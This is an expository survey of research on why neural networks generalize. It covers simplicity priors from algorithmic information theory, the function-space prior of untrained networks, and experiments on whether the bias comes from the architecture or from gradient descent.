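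Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, of the two rules modulo 19, a short program can select "return x" after the first example. The longer rule contains the numbers 4, 8 and 11, so a program could select it before seeing all three examples only if a programmer had written equivalent information into the code. "Return x" is therefore more accessible from an ordinary vantage point, even though both rules fit the data equally well.

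### Does the theorem justify the prior?

The theorem shows that no accessible rival predicts much better than M^q, but not that M^q predicts well. If the data are coin flips that nothing in q helps to predict, M^q loses about one bit per digit, but so does every reasonable rival, and the theorem still holds. Ebtekar and colleagues say they can't be sure that M^q will predict accurately.

Sterkenburg compares optimality arguments of this kind to one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who conceded that nobody can prove induction reliable but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method can. Optimality is still a reason to prefer M^q to a method whose loss might exceed that of accessible rivals by an unlimited amount. It is a much weaker reason to trust a particular prediction, because the theorem limits the total difference in loss over a whole sequence, and a single bad prediction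 can account for all of the difference the theorem allows.

The theorem also holds for every q. A learner could store the longer rule where a one-bit pointer can reach it. Like the learner with the second language, it would predict that 0 goes to 9, and the theorem would apply to it as well. Ebtekar and colleagues could answer that a learner doesn't choose its vantage point, whereas a theorist can choose any language. That explains why a given learner makes its predictions, but not why the arrangement of its store should match the world.

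Storing information doesn't by itself make it accessible, so its arrangement matters. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to a particular book would be as complex as the book itself, unless it was one of a few favourites the librarians had put on display. The choice of what to display is an inductive bias. Past success can't justify that choice without a further assumption, because a no free lunch result also holds for learning from earlier tasks.

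This theorem also differs from Wolpert's in that it bounds log loss, whereas Wolpert's uses zero-one loss. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the bound fails for zero-one loss. Suppose an adversary always picks the digit that M^q considers less probable. Over 1,000 digits, M^q guesses wrong 1,000 times, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" is wrong at most 500 times. The log loss of M^q can stay close to 1,000 bits because M^q gives nearly every digit a probability just under one half. No program can compute this sequence from q, so it may never occur in practice, but a general bound for zero-one loss remains a conjecture.

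Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how the data are generated. If a computable random process generates the data, the expected loss of M^q exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most about the complexity of the process given q. They consider this result less satisfactory than their main theorem, because a learner's information limits which rivals it can build but not how complex its surroundings are.

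This is, however, the more relevant result for explaining why a learner succeeds. It implies that the learner will predict well if the process that generates the data is simple given what the learner already has and isn't too noisy. Whether this is true of photographs or text is an empirical question. Applying the explanation to neural networks would also require evidence that they behave roughly like M^q, and Ebtekar and colleagues claim only preliminary support for that.

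## What do untrained networks already prefer?

Solomonoff's prior comes from running programs whose bits are chosen by coin tosses. Choosing a neural network's weights at random similarly defines a prior over functions. Researchers can estimate this prior by drawing the weights many times and counting how often the network computes each function. The networks are untrained, so neither gradient descent nor data can explain why some functions appear more often than others.

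### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the *parameter-function map*, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network then computes. Many settings give the same function, since a tiny change to one weight usually changes no labels. The *function-space prior* gives each function f the weight

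P(f) = probability that randomly drawn weights make the network compute f

A single unit is enough for an example. Suppose each figure is either big or small and either red or blue, so there are four figures and 16 possible yes-or-no labelings. Let s be 1 for big and −1 for small, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The unit outputs yes if w₁s + w₂c + b is above zero, where w₁, w₂ and b are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero.

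| Labelings | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| always yes, always no, big, small, red, blue | 6 | 10.8% |
| yes for exactly one figure, or no for exactly one | 8 | 4.4% |
| yes for big red and small blue only, or for the other two only | 2 | 0% |

If all 16 labelings of the four figures were equally likely, each would have a probability of 6.25%. Suppose the big red and small red figures are labeled yes and the big blue one is labeled no. Two labelings fit these examples, "red" and "everything except big blue". Their prior probabilities make it 71% likely that the small blue figure is a no, compared with 50% if both labelings were equally likely. The difference comes from how the unit combines its inputs and from the distribution of its weights.

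### Counting random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same for a network with seven yes/no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. Its units were *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which replace negative values with zero. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew its weights ten million times from each of several distributions, and ten billion times from one.

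Some functions came up far more often than others. The r-th most frequent function had a probability of roughly 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, the number of possible functions. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, whereas it would be 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely. The choice of weight distribution made little difference.

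Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities of functions range over 39 orders of magnitude, but most of this range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below one in ten billion. If the formula holds for all functions, about 78% of random draws produce functions rarer than that.

To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 labels and applied the *Lempel-Ziv* compression method, which splits a string into fewer words when its patterns repeat. A function's complexity is 7 (the base-2 logarithm of 128) times the average number of words from reading the string forwards and backwards. The two constant functions get a complexity of 7, and a function that averages 12 words gets 84. In a sample of 100 million draws, all the high-probability functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the length of the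 shortest logical formula for the function, also correlated with probability.

The pattern fits an upper limit from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × complexity of f + b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the function. If a is 1, every extra bit of complexity halves the limit, just as every extra bit of length halves a program's weight in Solomonoff's prior. The limit applies to many maps that are simple to describe and send many inputs to the same output. It describes the form a strong bias would take, but doesn't prove that such a map is biased at all.

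When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the small network, its error on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the target, and it did not generalize on random targets. To test larger networks, they used a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which turns a prior into a guarantee. Let P(U) be the prior probability that random weights give all m training examples their correct labels. A learner that picks weights at random among those that fit then has, with probability at least 1 − δ,

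−ln(1 − expected true error) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

They estimated P(U) from a formula for infinitely wide networks and compared the bound with the error of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent on 10,000 images. The task was to tell the first five classes of each dataset from the last five.

| Dataset | Network | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
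| MNIST | fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The first MNIST bound implies that a network with random weights labels all 10,000 digits correctly with a probability of about 2^(−2,000). If all labelings were equally likely, the probability would be 2^(−10,000). The bounds for CIFAR-10 are close to the 50% error of random guessing, so they guarantee almost nothing for photographs. They also depend on the assumed spread of the weights. With the spread that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured in trained networks, the bounds rose above 50%.

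### Changing the prior

A network that favours simple functions and also generalizes might generalize for some other reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, therefore changed the prior and measured the effect on the error. This is difficult with ReLUs, because the size of the random weights barely affects their prior. They instead used *tanh* units, which squeeze every number smoothly into the range from −1 to 1, because larger weights weaken a tanh network's preference for simple functions.

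Their network had ten layers of 40 units and the same seven yes/no inputs. They varied the standard deviation of the initial weights (the weight scale) from 1 to 8, then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors. On simple targets, networks that started at scale 8 had much higher error on the other 64 inputs than those that started at scale 1. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

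The prior at scale 8 still strongly favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias is not enough to offset the number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so there are about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many with complexity 120 as with complexity 20.

- If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), each of the complex functions is 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable than each of the simple ones. The two groups are then equally probable as wholes.
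- If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−0.8K), each complex function is still 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times less probable. But the complex group as a whole is now 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable as the simple group.

So a network can be more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one, and still compute a complex function almost every time. At scale 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, as in the first case. At scale 8, complex functions had most of the total probability.

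A larger weight scale also changes where gradient descent starts, and this could raise the error by itself. To check that the prior was responsible, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training without using the training process at all:

probability of ending at complexity K ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

Here P(K) is the total prior probability of functions with complexity K, m is the number of training examples, and ε is the share of all inputs that a function labels wrongly. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. The average is over the five most accurate functions at each complexity. These predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks at both weight scales, for three targets and several training-set sizes. Using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference.

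They also trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error again rose with the weight scale, and also with depth, which has a similar effect on the prior. When they replaced some MNIST labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the smaller scale shrank. They could not calculate the second factor in the formula for these networks, so the evidence for the prior's role is weaker than in the small network. They also could not make the preference for simplicity much stronger, so the experiments only show the effect of weakening it.

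### Which components matter?

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared many architectures with random weights. They evaluated each network on a grid of points with two coordinates between −1 and 1, which turns its function into a greyscale picture. One of their complexity measures splits the picture into waves and takes the average frequency, weighted by each wave's strength:

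complexity = Σ (strength of frequency k × k) / Σ (strength of frequency k)

The second does the same with polynomials of increasing degree, and the third uses Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures correlated closely.

| Lower complexity | No effect | Higher complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar units | Number of units per layer | Other units, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the constant terms | Large weights |
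| Layer normalization | | More layers |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

*Layer normalization* rescales the numbers inside a layer to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and *residual connections* add a layer's input to its output. ReLU networks stay simple even with large weights and many layers, so they are an exception to two entries in the right-hand column. Doubling the input of a ReLU only doubles its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the function without changing its shape. In a tanh unit, large weights turn the gradual rise from −1 to 1 into a sudden jump, and additional layers add more jumps.

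Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between frequencies, by adding up waves of every frequency with random strengths. Its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but they found it practically useless.

Teney and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity is not a general property of neural networks. This limits the argument from algorithmic information theory, since the parameter-function map of a tanh network is also easy to describe. Their results appear to conflict with those of Valle Pérez and colleagues, partly because the two groups used different measures. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the probabilities of individual functions, while Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of typical random networks, which also depends on how many complex functions there are.

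ReLU and tanh networks produce visibly different patterns, and a single complexity score does not capture the difference. Teney and colleagues consider a match in complexity helpful but "hardly sufficient" for generalization.

### Simple data

A preference for simple functions helps only if real targets are simple by a similar measure. Goldblum and colleagues connect the two with their own no free lunch theorem:

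*Give each of n examples a random label from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p then satisfies*

average loss of p ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + constant)

The loss is log loss with natural logarithms, ln C is the loss from giving all classes equal probability, and K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier. The proof treats a classifier as a way to compress labels:

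1. If a classifier gives the correct labels high probabilities, a standard code can store them in about −Σ log₂ p(correct label) bits.
2. Adding the classifier's own program gives a complete description of the labels, for anyone who has the inputs.
3. Random labels almost never have a description much shorter than n log₂ C bits.
4. The classifier therefore can't save many more bits on the labels than its own program takes up.

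For 50,000 images with ten classes, assigning equal probability to each class gives a loss of 2.30. If the labels are random, a classifier of 10,000 bits can lower this by only about 0.14. The theorem sets no useful limit for much larger classifiers, such as the small Inception network that fitted random labels. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, which concerns the labels of unseen inputs, this one concerns the labels in the dataset.

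Real datasets are far from random by this standard. Goldblum and colleagues used a standard program to compress Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes. After random shuffling, the same data took 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes, so the order of the text accounts for much of its compression. They then compressed labels with trained networks, counting the bits for the network, its errors and the decoding program. The total was well below n log₂ C bits for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried.

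They also trained a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, on tables of data such as records of flight delays. Each column of a table became one pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. The network still predicted well, and a bound based on its compressed size accounted for most of its accuracy:

true error ≤ training error + √((compressed size in bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

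With 100,000 examples, a compressed size of 10,000 bits and δ = 1%, the last term is about 19 percentage points. This is good evidence that an image network can find simple solutions to problems unrelated to images, but weaker evidence about what the architecture favours by itself, because gradient descent fitted the weights. Goldblum and colleagues also restricted training to between 250 and 2,000 adjustable directions and rounded the weights, which makes a compressible solution more likely.

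### Random language models

Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained networks. They gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, random weights and had it generate sequences of ten 0s and 1s. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Among a million sequences, each generated with new random weights, simple sequences were far more frequent than complex ones. The random networks could also complete simple sequences with better than chance accuracy.

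A second test used sequences of 100 symbols, with 100,000 samples from each source.

| Source | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, random weights | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, random weights | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The difference between random networks and coin flips is statistically certain, given so many samples, but very small. It is about 1% of the difference that training makes for GPT-2 Base, so most of the low complexity of a trained GPT-2's output comes from training. A source that printed one constant sequence in every 270 and flipped coins for the rest would have about the same mean complexity as the random networks. Constant sequences would then be far more likely than any other individual sequence, yet nearly all of the output would be noise. So the result supports a preference for individual simple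 sequences, but does not show that a random GPT-2 typically produces simple ones.

Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in GPT-3. The probability it assigns to a number sequence falls exponentially with the length of the shortest arithmetic formula for that sequence. But GPT-3 had already learned from a vast amount of text, so this does not show what its architecture favoured before training.

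### Partly trained networks

Other experiments use random networks for practical tasks. All of them fit something to a task, though people often cite them as evidence for the power of architecture.

| Experiment | Left random | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects with random filters | The filters | A classifier that uses their output |
| Repairing an image with an untrained network | The network's input and starting weights | All the weights, to the damaged image |
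| Solving algorithmic tasks with a random transformer | The middle layers | The input and output layers |
| Prompting a random transformer | All the weights | The prompt |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, and *pooling* then summarizes the results for each neighbourhood. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) investigated why this works well even with random filters. They found that certain combinations of convolution and pooling respond selectively to particular frequencies and are insensitive to shifts of the image, whatever the filters. They attributed a "surprising fraction" of the performance of some leading methods of the time to architecture alone. They also used random weights to compare candidate architectures quickly, which is itself a way of fitting the architecture to the data.

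Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, repaired images with a convolutional network that had not been trained on any other image. The network's input is a fixed list of random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts all its weights until its output resembles the damaged image. If training stops early enough, the output looks better than the damaged image. This works because the network fits a natural image much faster than noise, as *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) demonstrates. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that the network fits low frequencies first, so early stopping filters out fine detail, including much of the noise.

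The method works well, but others do better. *Deep Learning for Image Super-resolution* (2019), a survey of methods for enlarging images, reports that it scores about 1 decibel above standard interpolation and 2 decibels below networks trained on many images, which means its mean squared error is about 58% higher than theirs. For removing noise, *DeepRED* (2019) describes the method's results as slightly weaker than those of CBM3D, an established method that uses no neural network.

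Since the result depends on when training stops, it might reflect the path of gradient descent more than the function-space prior. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) reduced the reliance on the path by adding noise to gradient descent, so that it samples from the posterior instead of moving toward a single best fit. This removed the need for early stopping and improved the repaired images, which suggests that the prior explains part of the result.

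The *transformer*, the architecture behind GPT-2, turns each input symbol into a list of numbers (its *embedding*), processes these lists in several layers and converts the result into scores for the possible outputs. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Zhong and Andreas kept the middle layers random and trained only the embeddings and the output conversion. These networks reached perfect accuracy on four algorithmic tasks from all ten random starts, and sometimes did better than fully trained networks of an older type. In general, both the embeddings and the output conversion had to be trained. The random layers therefore contain useful operations, but training has to find embeddings and an output conversion that use them.

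*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer whose weights are all random can, with a suitable prompt, reproduce the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a classical method that predicts a weighted average of known values and gives nearby examples more weight. Whoever writes the prompt supplies this preference for nearby examples, so the theorem does not show that a random transformer would have it without such a prompt.

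## Does the bias come from the architecture or the optimizer?

Random weights already favour some functions over others, but practitioners train networks by gradient descent, which could preserve, strengthen or replace that preference. According to the *volume hypothesis*, trained networks generalize because, among all the weights that fit the training data perfectly, those that generalize well take up most of the volume, so almost any search that reaches a perfect fit will reach a good solution. The rival explanation is that bad solutions are plentiful and gradient descent avoids them. Vardi uses the term *implicit bias* for a preference that comes from the training algorithm itself rather than from an explicit penalty.

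### The smallest exact fit

Linear regression shows how an optimizer can choose between perfect fits. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input (1, 2) and label 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). If the loss is half the squared error, each step of gradient descent is

new weights = old weights + η × (5 − prediction) × (1, 2)

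where η is the step size. The table starts from zero and uses η = 0.1.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 4.375 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Every step adds a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights stay on the line through zero and (1, 2). The only exact fit on that line is (1, 2) itself, which is also the exact fit with the smallest *norm*, √(w₁² + w₂²). Every exact fit has the form (1, 2) + t × (2, −1). Since (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, the squared norm is 5 + 5t², which is smallest when t is zero.

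The argument also works for more weights and examples. Gradient descent starting from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Any other exact fit differs from the solution it reaches by a vector perpendicular to all of those inputs, and so has a larger norm.

The result depends on the starting point. When training starts at (4, −2), the model again predicts 0 at first for the training input, so gradient descent takes the same steps as before and ends at (5, 0). For the new input (1, 0), this solution predicts 5, while the smallest-norm solution predicts 1. The training example doesn't show which prediction is right.

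Random search has a different bias from gradient descent. If we draw both weights uniformly from −10 to 10 and keep only pairs that fit almost exactly, w₁ is about equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and so is the prediction for (1, 0). If we instead draw the weights from a standard normal distribution, the pairs that fit centre on (1, 2), and w₁ has a standard deviation of about 0.9. So with a suitable prior, random search can favour the same solution as gradient descent, although individual draws still vary.

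A similar result holds for classification. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, cite a 2018 proof that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a linear classifier converges to the one with the largest *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Deep networks are harder to analyze, and in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found no consensus on what bias SGD gives them.

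### Good and bad solutions

SGD can reach bad interpolating solutions if the loss favours them. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, used SGD to fit 11 training examples with a "poisoned" loss that also rewarded the network for getting five test examples wrong. SGD found such solutions with this loss but not with the ordinary one.

The volume hypothesis attributes this to the number of weights. A solution is *flat* if its weights can change a lot without raising the loss much. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a solution twice as flat in each of N directions occupies 2^N times the volume. With only 100 weights, this is a factor of about 10³⁰. The poisoned solutions had much smaller volumes. But many small regions can have more total volume than one big region, so the volume of individual solutions doesn't determine which kind a random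 search would find.

One way to test whether the bias comes from the optimizer is to change the optimizer. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes a 13-layer image network trained with 13 different methods, 11 of them gradient methods. With every method, the network generalized far better than a linear model, so generalization probably doesn't depend on the details of one algorithm. But the 13 methods could share a bias, for example because they all improve the weights gradually from a random start.

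*Guess and check* draws all the weights at random, discards them if the network makes any training error, and repeats until a network fits every training example. Chiang and colleagues found that search methods without gradients reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples. They concluded that networks can generalize without the implicit bias of gradient descent.

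### A better start for gradient descent

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. With each method, they collected 2,000 networks that correctly labeled 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, the two methods did about equally well, with an average test accuracy of 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With the standard initialization, which adjusts the size of the random weights to each layer, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while the average for guess and check stayed about the same.

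The difference comes from the size of the network's outputs. Rescaling a layer's weights in the ReLU network doesn't change which class it predicts, so the scale doesn't affect guess and check. With SGD, large weights give large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once the network gets every training label right. The gradients then almost vanish, and training stops with the decision boundary still close to some examples.

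Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already made no training errors, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. This contradicts the volume hypothesis at this scale, because the solutions SGD tends to find must make up only a small part of the volume. But random solutions still did much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so gradient descent isn't the only source of useful bias.

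They then varied the size of three networks: LeNet, a fully connected network, and a small *ResNet* (a convolutional network with residual connections). The tasks were to tell two digits apart or to tell birds from ships in CIFAR-10.

| Change | Accuracy of random solutions | Accuracy with SGD | Chance that random weights fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More units per layer | About the same | Higher | About the same |
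| More layers | Lower | Lower or the same | Lower |

Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. They attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, because depth also harmed random solutions. Chiang and colleagues had concluded that greater width increases the volume of good solutions, but they compared networks with similar normalized loss, which is the loss corrected for the size of the weights. Peleg and Hein showed that a different correction reverses this conclusion. Their own main comparison uses test accuracy, which needs no correction.

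Even the narrowest networks generalized well when Peleg and Hein trained them on 400 examples. Some setting of their weights therefore fits the smaller training sets and also does well on new images, but SGD didn't find it from a few examples.

These results come from training sets of at most 32 digits or 24 photographs. Random guessing gets 32 binary labels all correct about once in 4.3 billion tries, and each further example doubles the number of tries needed. Peleg and Hein note that deep networks often generalize very well with more data. They suspect that deep networks found by guess and check would too, but finding them would take too many tries to test this.

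### Larger training sets

Mingard and colleagues avoided the search by using a formula for infinitely wide networks. They compared two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S:

- P_SGD(f | S) = probability that training by SGD ends at f
- P_B(f | S) = probability that random weights give f, if we keep only weights that fit S

The second is the posterior that comes from the function-space prior. To make the functions countable, the researchers treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to separate even from odd digits. The researchers trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images and drew a million samples from the formula for this posterior.

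There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label the 100 test images, but a few tens of these labelings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods typically gave each of them probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimizers and with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing. They also tested a text network trained on 45,000 film reviews. They concluded that the prior is the main source of inductive bias and that SGD has a smaller effect.

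The agreement is less surprising than it seems given 10³⁰ possible functions. If every image independently had a 1.6% chance of a wrong label, about 20% of networks would label all 100 correctly and so implement the same function. Two accurate methods that tend to mislabel the same images will therefore produce many of the same functions, even if they reach them differently. The similar error rates are better evidence for the volume hypothesis, because the random samples involve no gradient descent. But the formula is only an approximation for networks of finite width, and Peleg and Hein doubt that it applies to practical ones. Mingard and colleagues also cite larger differences found by others who sampled the posterior of finite networks directly.

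Here are results from both groups for different numbers of training examples:

| Training examples | Task | Error of random solutions | Error with gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Digits 0 and 7 | 17.2% | 3.7% |
| 301 | Radar signals from the ionosphere | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | Even and odd digits | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The advantage of gradient training shrinks from the top of the table to the bottom, but the tasks, networks and sampling methods also change, so the table can't show that more data caused the decline.

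Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested the effect of dataset size more directly. They noticed that earlier experiments with apparently contradictory results had used training sets of different sizes, and studied sizes in between. Their networks were *binary*, meaning each weight can take only two values, so the volume of a set of weight settings is the number of settings in it. The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates such counts with a random walk through the weight settings. It steers the walk away from accuracy levels already visited often, so the walk also reaches rare levels that random guessing would probably miss. The amount of steering needed shows how common each level is. Pakman and colleagues ran several such walks in parallel to estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy.

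The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, across several architectures and datasets. This would explain why Peleg and Hein found a large effect of SGD while Mingard and colleagues found a small one. These results don't establish that the advantage vanishes for large networks with ordinary weights. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* describes the volume hypothesis as an open question for wide and deep networks.

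### Why a random solution can generalize

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that most interpolating solutions generalize under one condition. The labels must come from a *teacher*, a network of the same depth as the trained network (the *student*) but much narrower. If p is the probability that random weights make the student compute the same function as the teacher, then guess and check has a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of examples N satisfies

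N > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

The idea of the proof is simple:

1. Write down a long list of random networks before seeing any data. Guess and check returns the first one that fits the training set.
2. A network equivalent to the teacher appears after about 1/p entries on average. It fits every possible training set, so the search never goes past it.
3. The search therefore chooses from about 1/p functions, all fixed in advance, so the argument that gave 1,065 examples for conjunctions applies here too.

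Next we show that p isn't too small. Suppose each weight can take Q values, including zero, all equally likely. The student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's units and ignore the student's other units. This fixes only the weights leading into the copied units and the output, and each takes its required value with probability 1/Q. All the other weights are free because they don't affect the output. Far more weight settings therefore compute a function that needs few units than one that needs them all.

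Suppose there are 20 inputs and four possible values per weight. The teacher has two hidden layers of 20 units, and the student has two layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the number of examples that guarantee an error below 10% with 95% probability.

| Basis of the guarantee | Weights that count | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight in the student | 1,023,001 | 14.2 million |
| The theorem, ordinary network | 21,441 | 297,000 |
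| The theorem, with a scaling factor for each unit | 4,822 | 67,000 |

The scaling factor multiplies a unit's incoming signal, so setting it to zero shuts the unit off. Shutting off the unneeded units is much more probable when each requires only this one number to be zero instead of many weights.

The theorem depends on the target as well as the architecture. If N labels are random, the chance p that random weights reproduce them is typically about 2^(−N) or less. ln(1/p) is then at least about 0.69N, so the formula can't guarantee an error below 69%, which is worse than guessing. Nobody knows whether a narrow teacher exists for photographs, since no network labels them without error. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match the accuracy of real networks on ImageNet. For the 18-layer ResNet, which has an error of about 30%, the teacher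 could have one eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 parameters. They consider this size plausible but can't check it, because training a narrow network may fail to find the right weights even if they exist.

The main theorem also requires weights with a limited number of values and labels without noise. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed both restrictions for deep ReLU networks. With continuous weights, exact copies of the teacher have zero volume, so they count approximate copies whose weights lie close to the right values. If a network of width w and depth d approximates the target closely, a random solution of width W and depth D has an error of at most roughly

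w × d × W × D / n

where n is the number of examples. This leaves out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs. The large network has about W²D weights, so the bound improves on a count of all the weights when wd is much smaller than W.

The version for noisy labels is weaker. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound approaches roughly W × ε for suitably chosen large training sets and depths, where W is the number of units per layer. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% wrong labels, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound also rises with W in the noiseless case, so it can't explain why SGD does better in wider networks.

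### One optimizer, two architectures

The effect of the starting scale in Peleg and Hein's experiment shows that crediting the architecture or the optimizer alone can be misleading. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved a stronger interaction between the two. A wide enough fully connected network can compute everything a convolutional one can, since training could set the unneeded weights to zero and make the others match a convolution's shared weights, but the usual training methods won't find that solution without a lot of data.

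The reason is a symmetry. Treat each input as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and suppose we rotate all training and test inputs in the same way. Each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, so rotating its weights along with the inputs leaves the sum unchanged. If the starting weights are independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero, every rotation of them is equally likely. SGD preserves this symmetry at every step. The trained network therefore makes the same predictions, with the same probabilities, whether or not we rotate the data, so it cannot use the fact that certain inputs are neighbouring pixels.

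Li and colleagues illustrate the drawback with inputs of d numbers, all zero except one, which is either 1 or −1 and equals the label. A learner with this symmetry can use only the norms of the inputs and the inner products between them. After fewer than d/2 examples, at least half of new inputs have their nonzero number in a position that hasn't occurred before. Their inner products with all the training inputs are zero whatever the label is, so the learner can only guess, and its overall error is at least 25%. With 3,072 numbers per input, as in CIFAR-10, the error stays at or above 25% for up to 1,535 examples. A learner that used the same weight for every position would need only one example.

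Their main theorem gives a larger gap. Each input consists of 2d random numbers from a normal distribution, and the label depends on whether the first d or the last d have the larger sum of squares. A two-layer convolutional network can learn this from a number of examples that doesn't depend on d. Any learner with the rotation symmetry needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to d² to get below a certain fixed error.

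The proof uses the fact that rotations don't affect the learner, which means the learner must learn every rotated version of the task equally well. Specifying one of these versions takes at least d(d − 1)/2 numbers, and each training label provides at most one bit of information. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, d is 1,536 and d(d − 1)/2 is about 1.2 million. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so 1.2 million isn't an exact number of examples.

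Li and colleagues also trained networks on a similar task with real CIFAR-10 images, where the label depended on which of two colour channels had the larger norm. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones. Both this task and the one in the theorem are artificial and suit convolution, so neither measures the gap between the two architectures for recognizing objects such as frogs or trucks.

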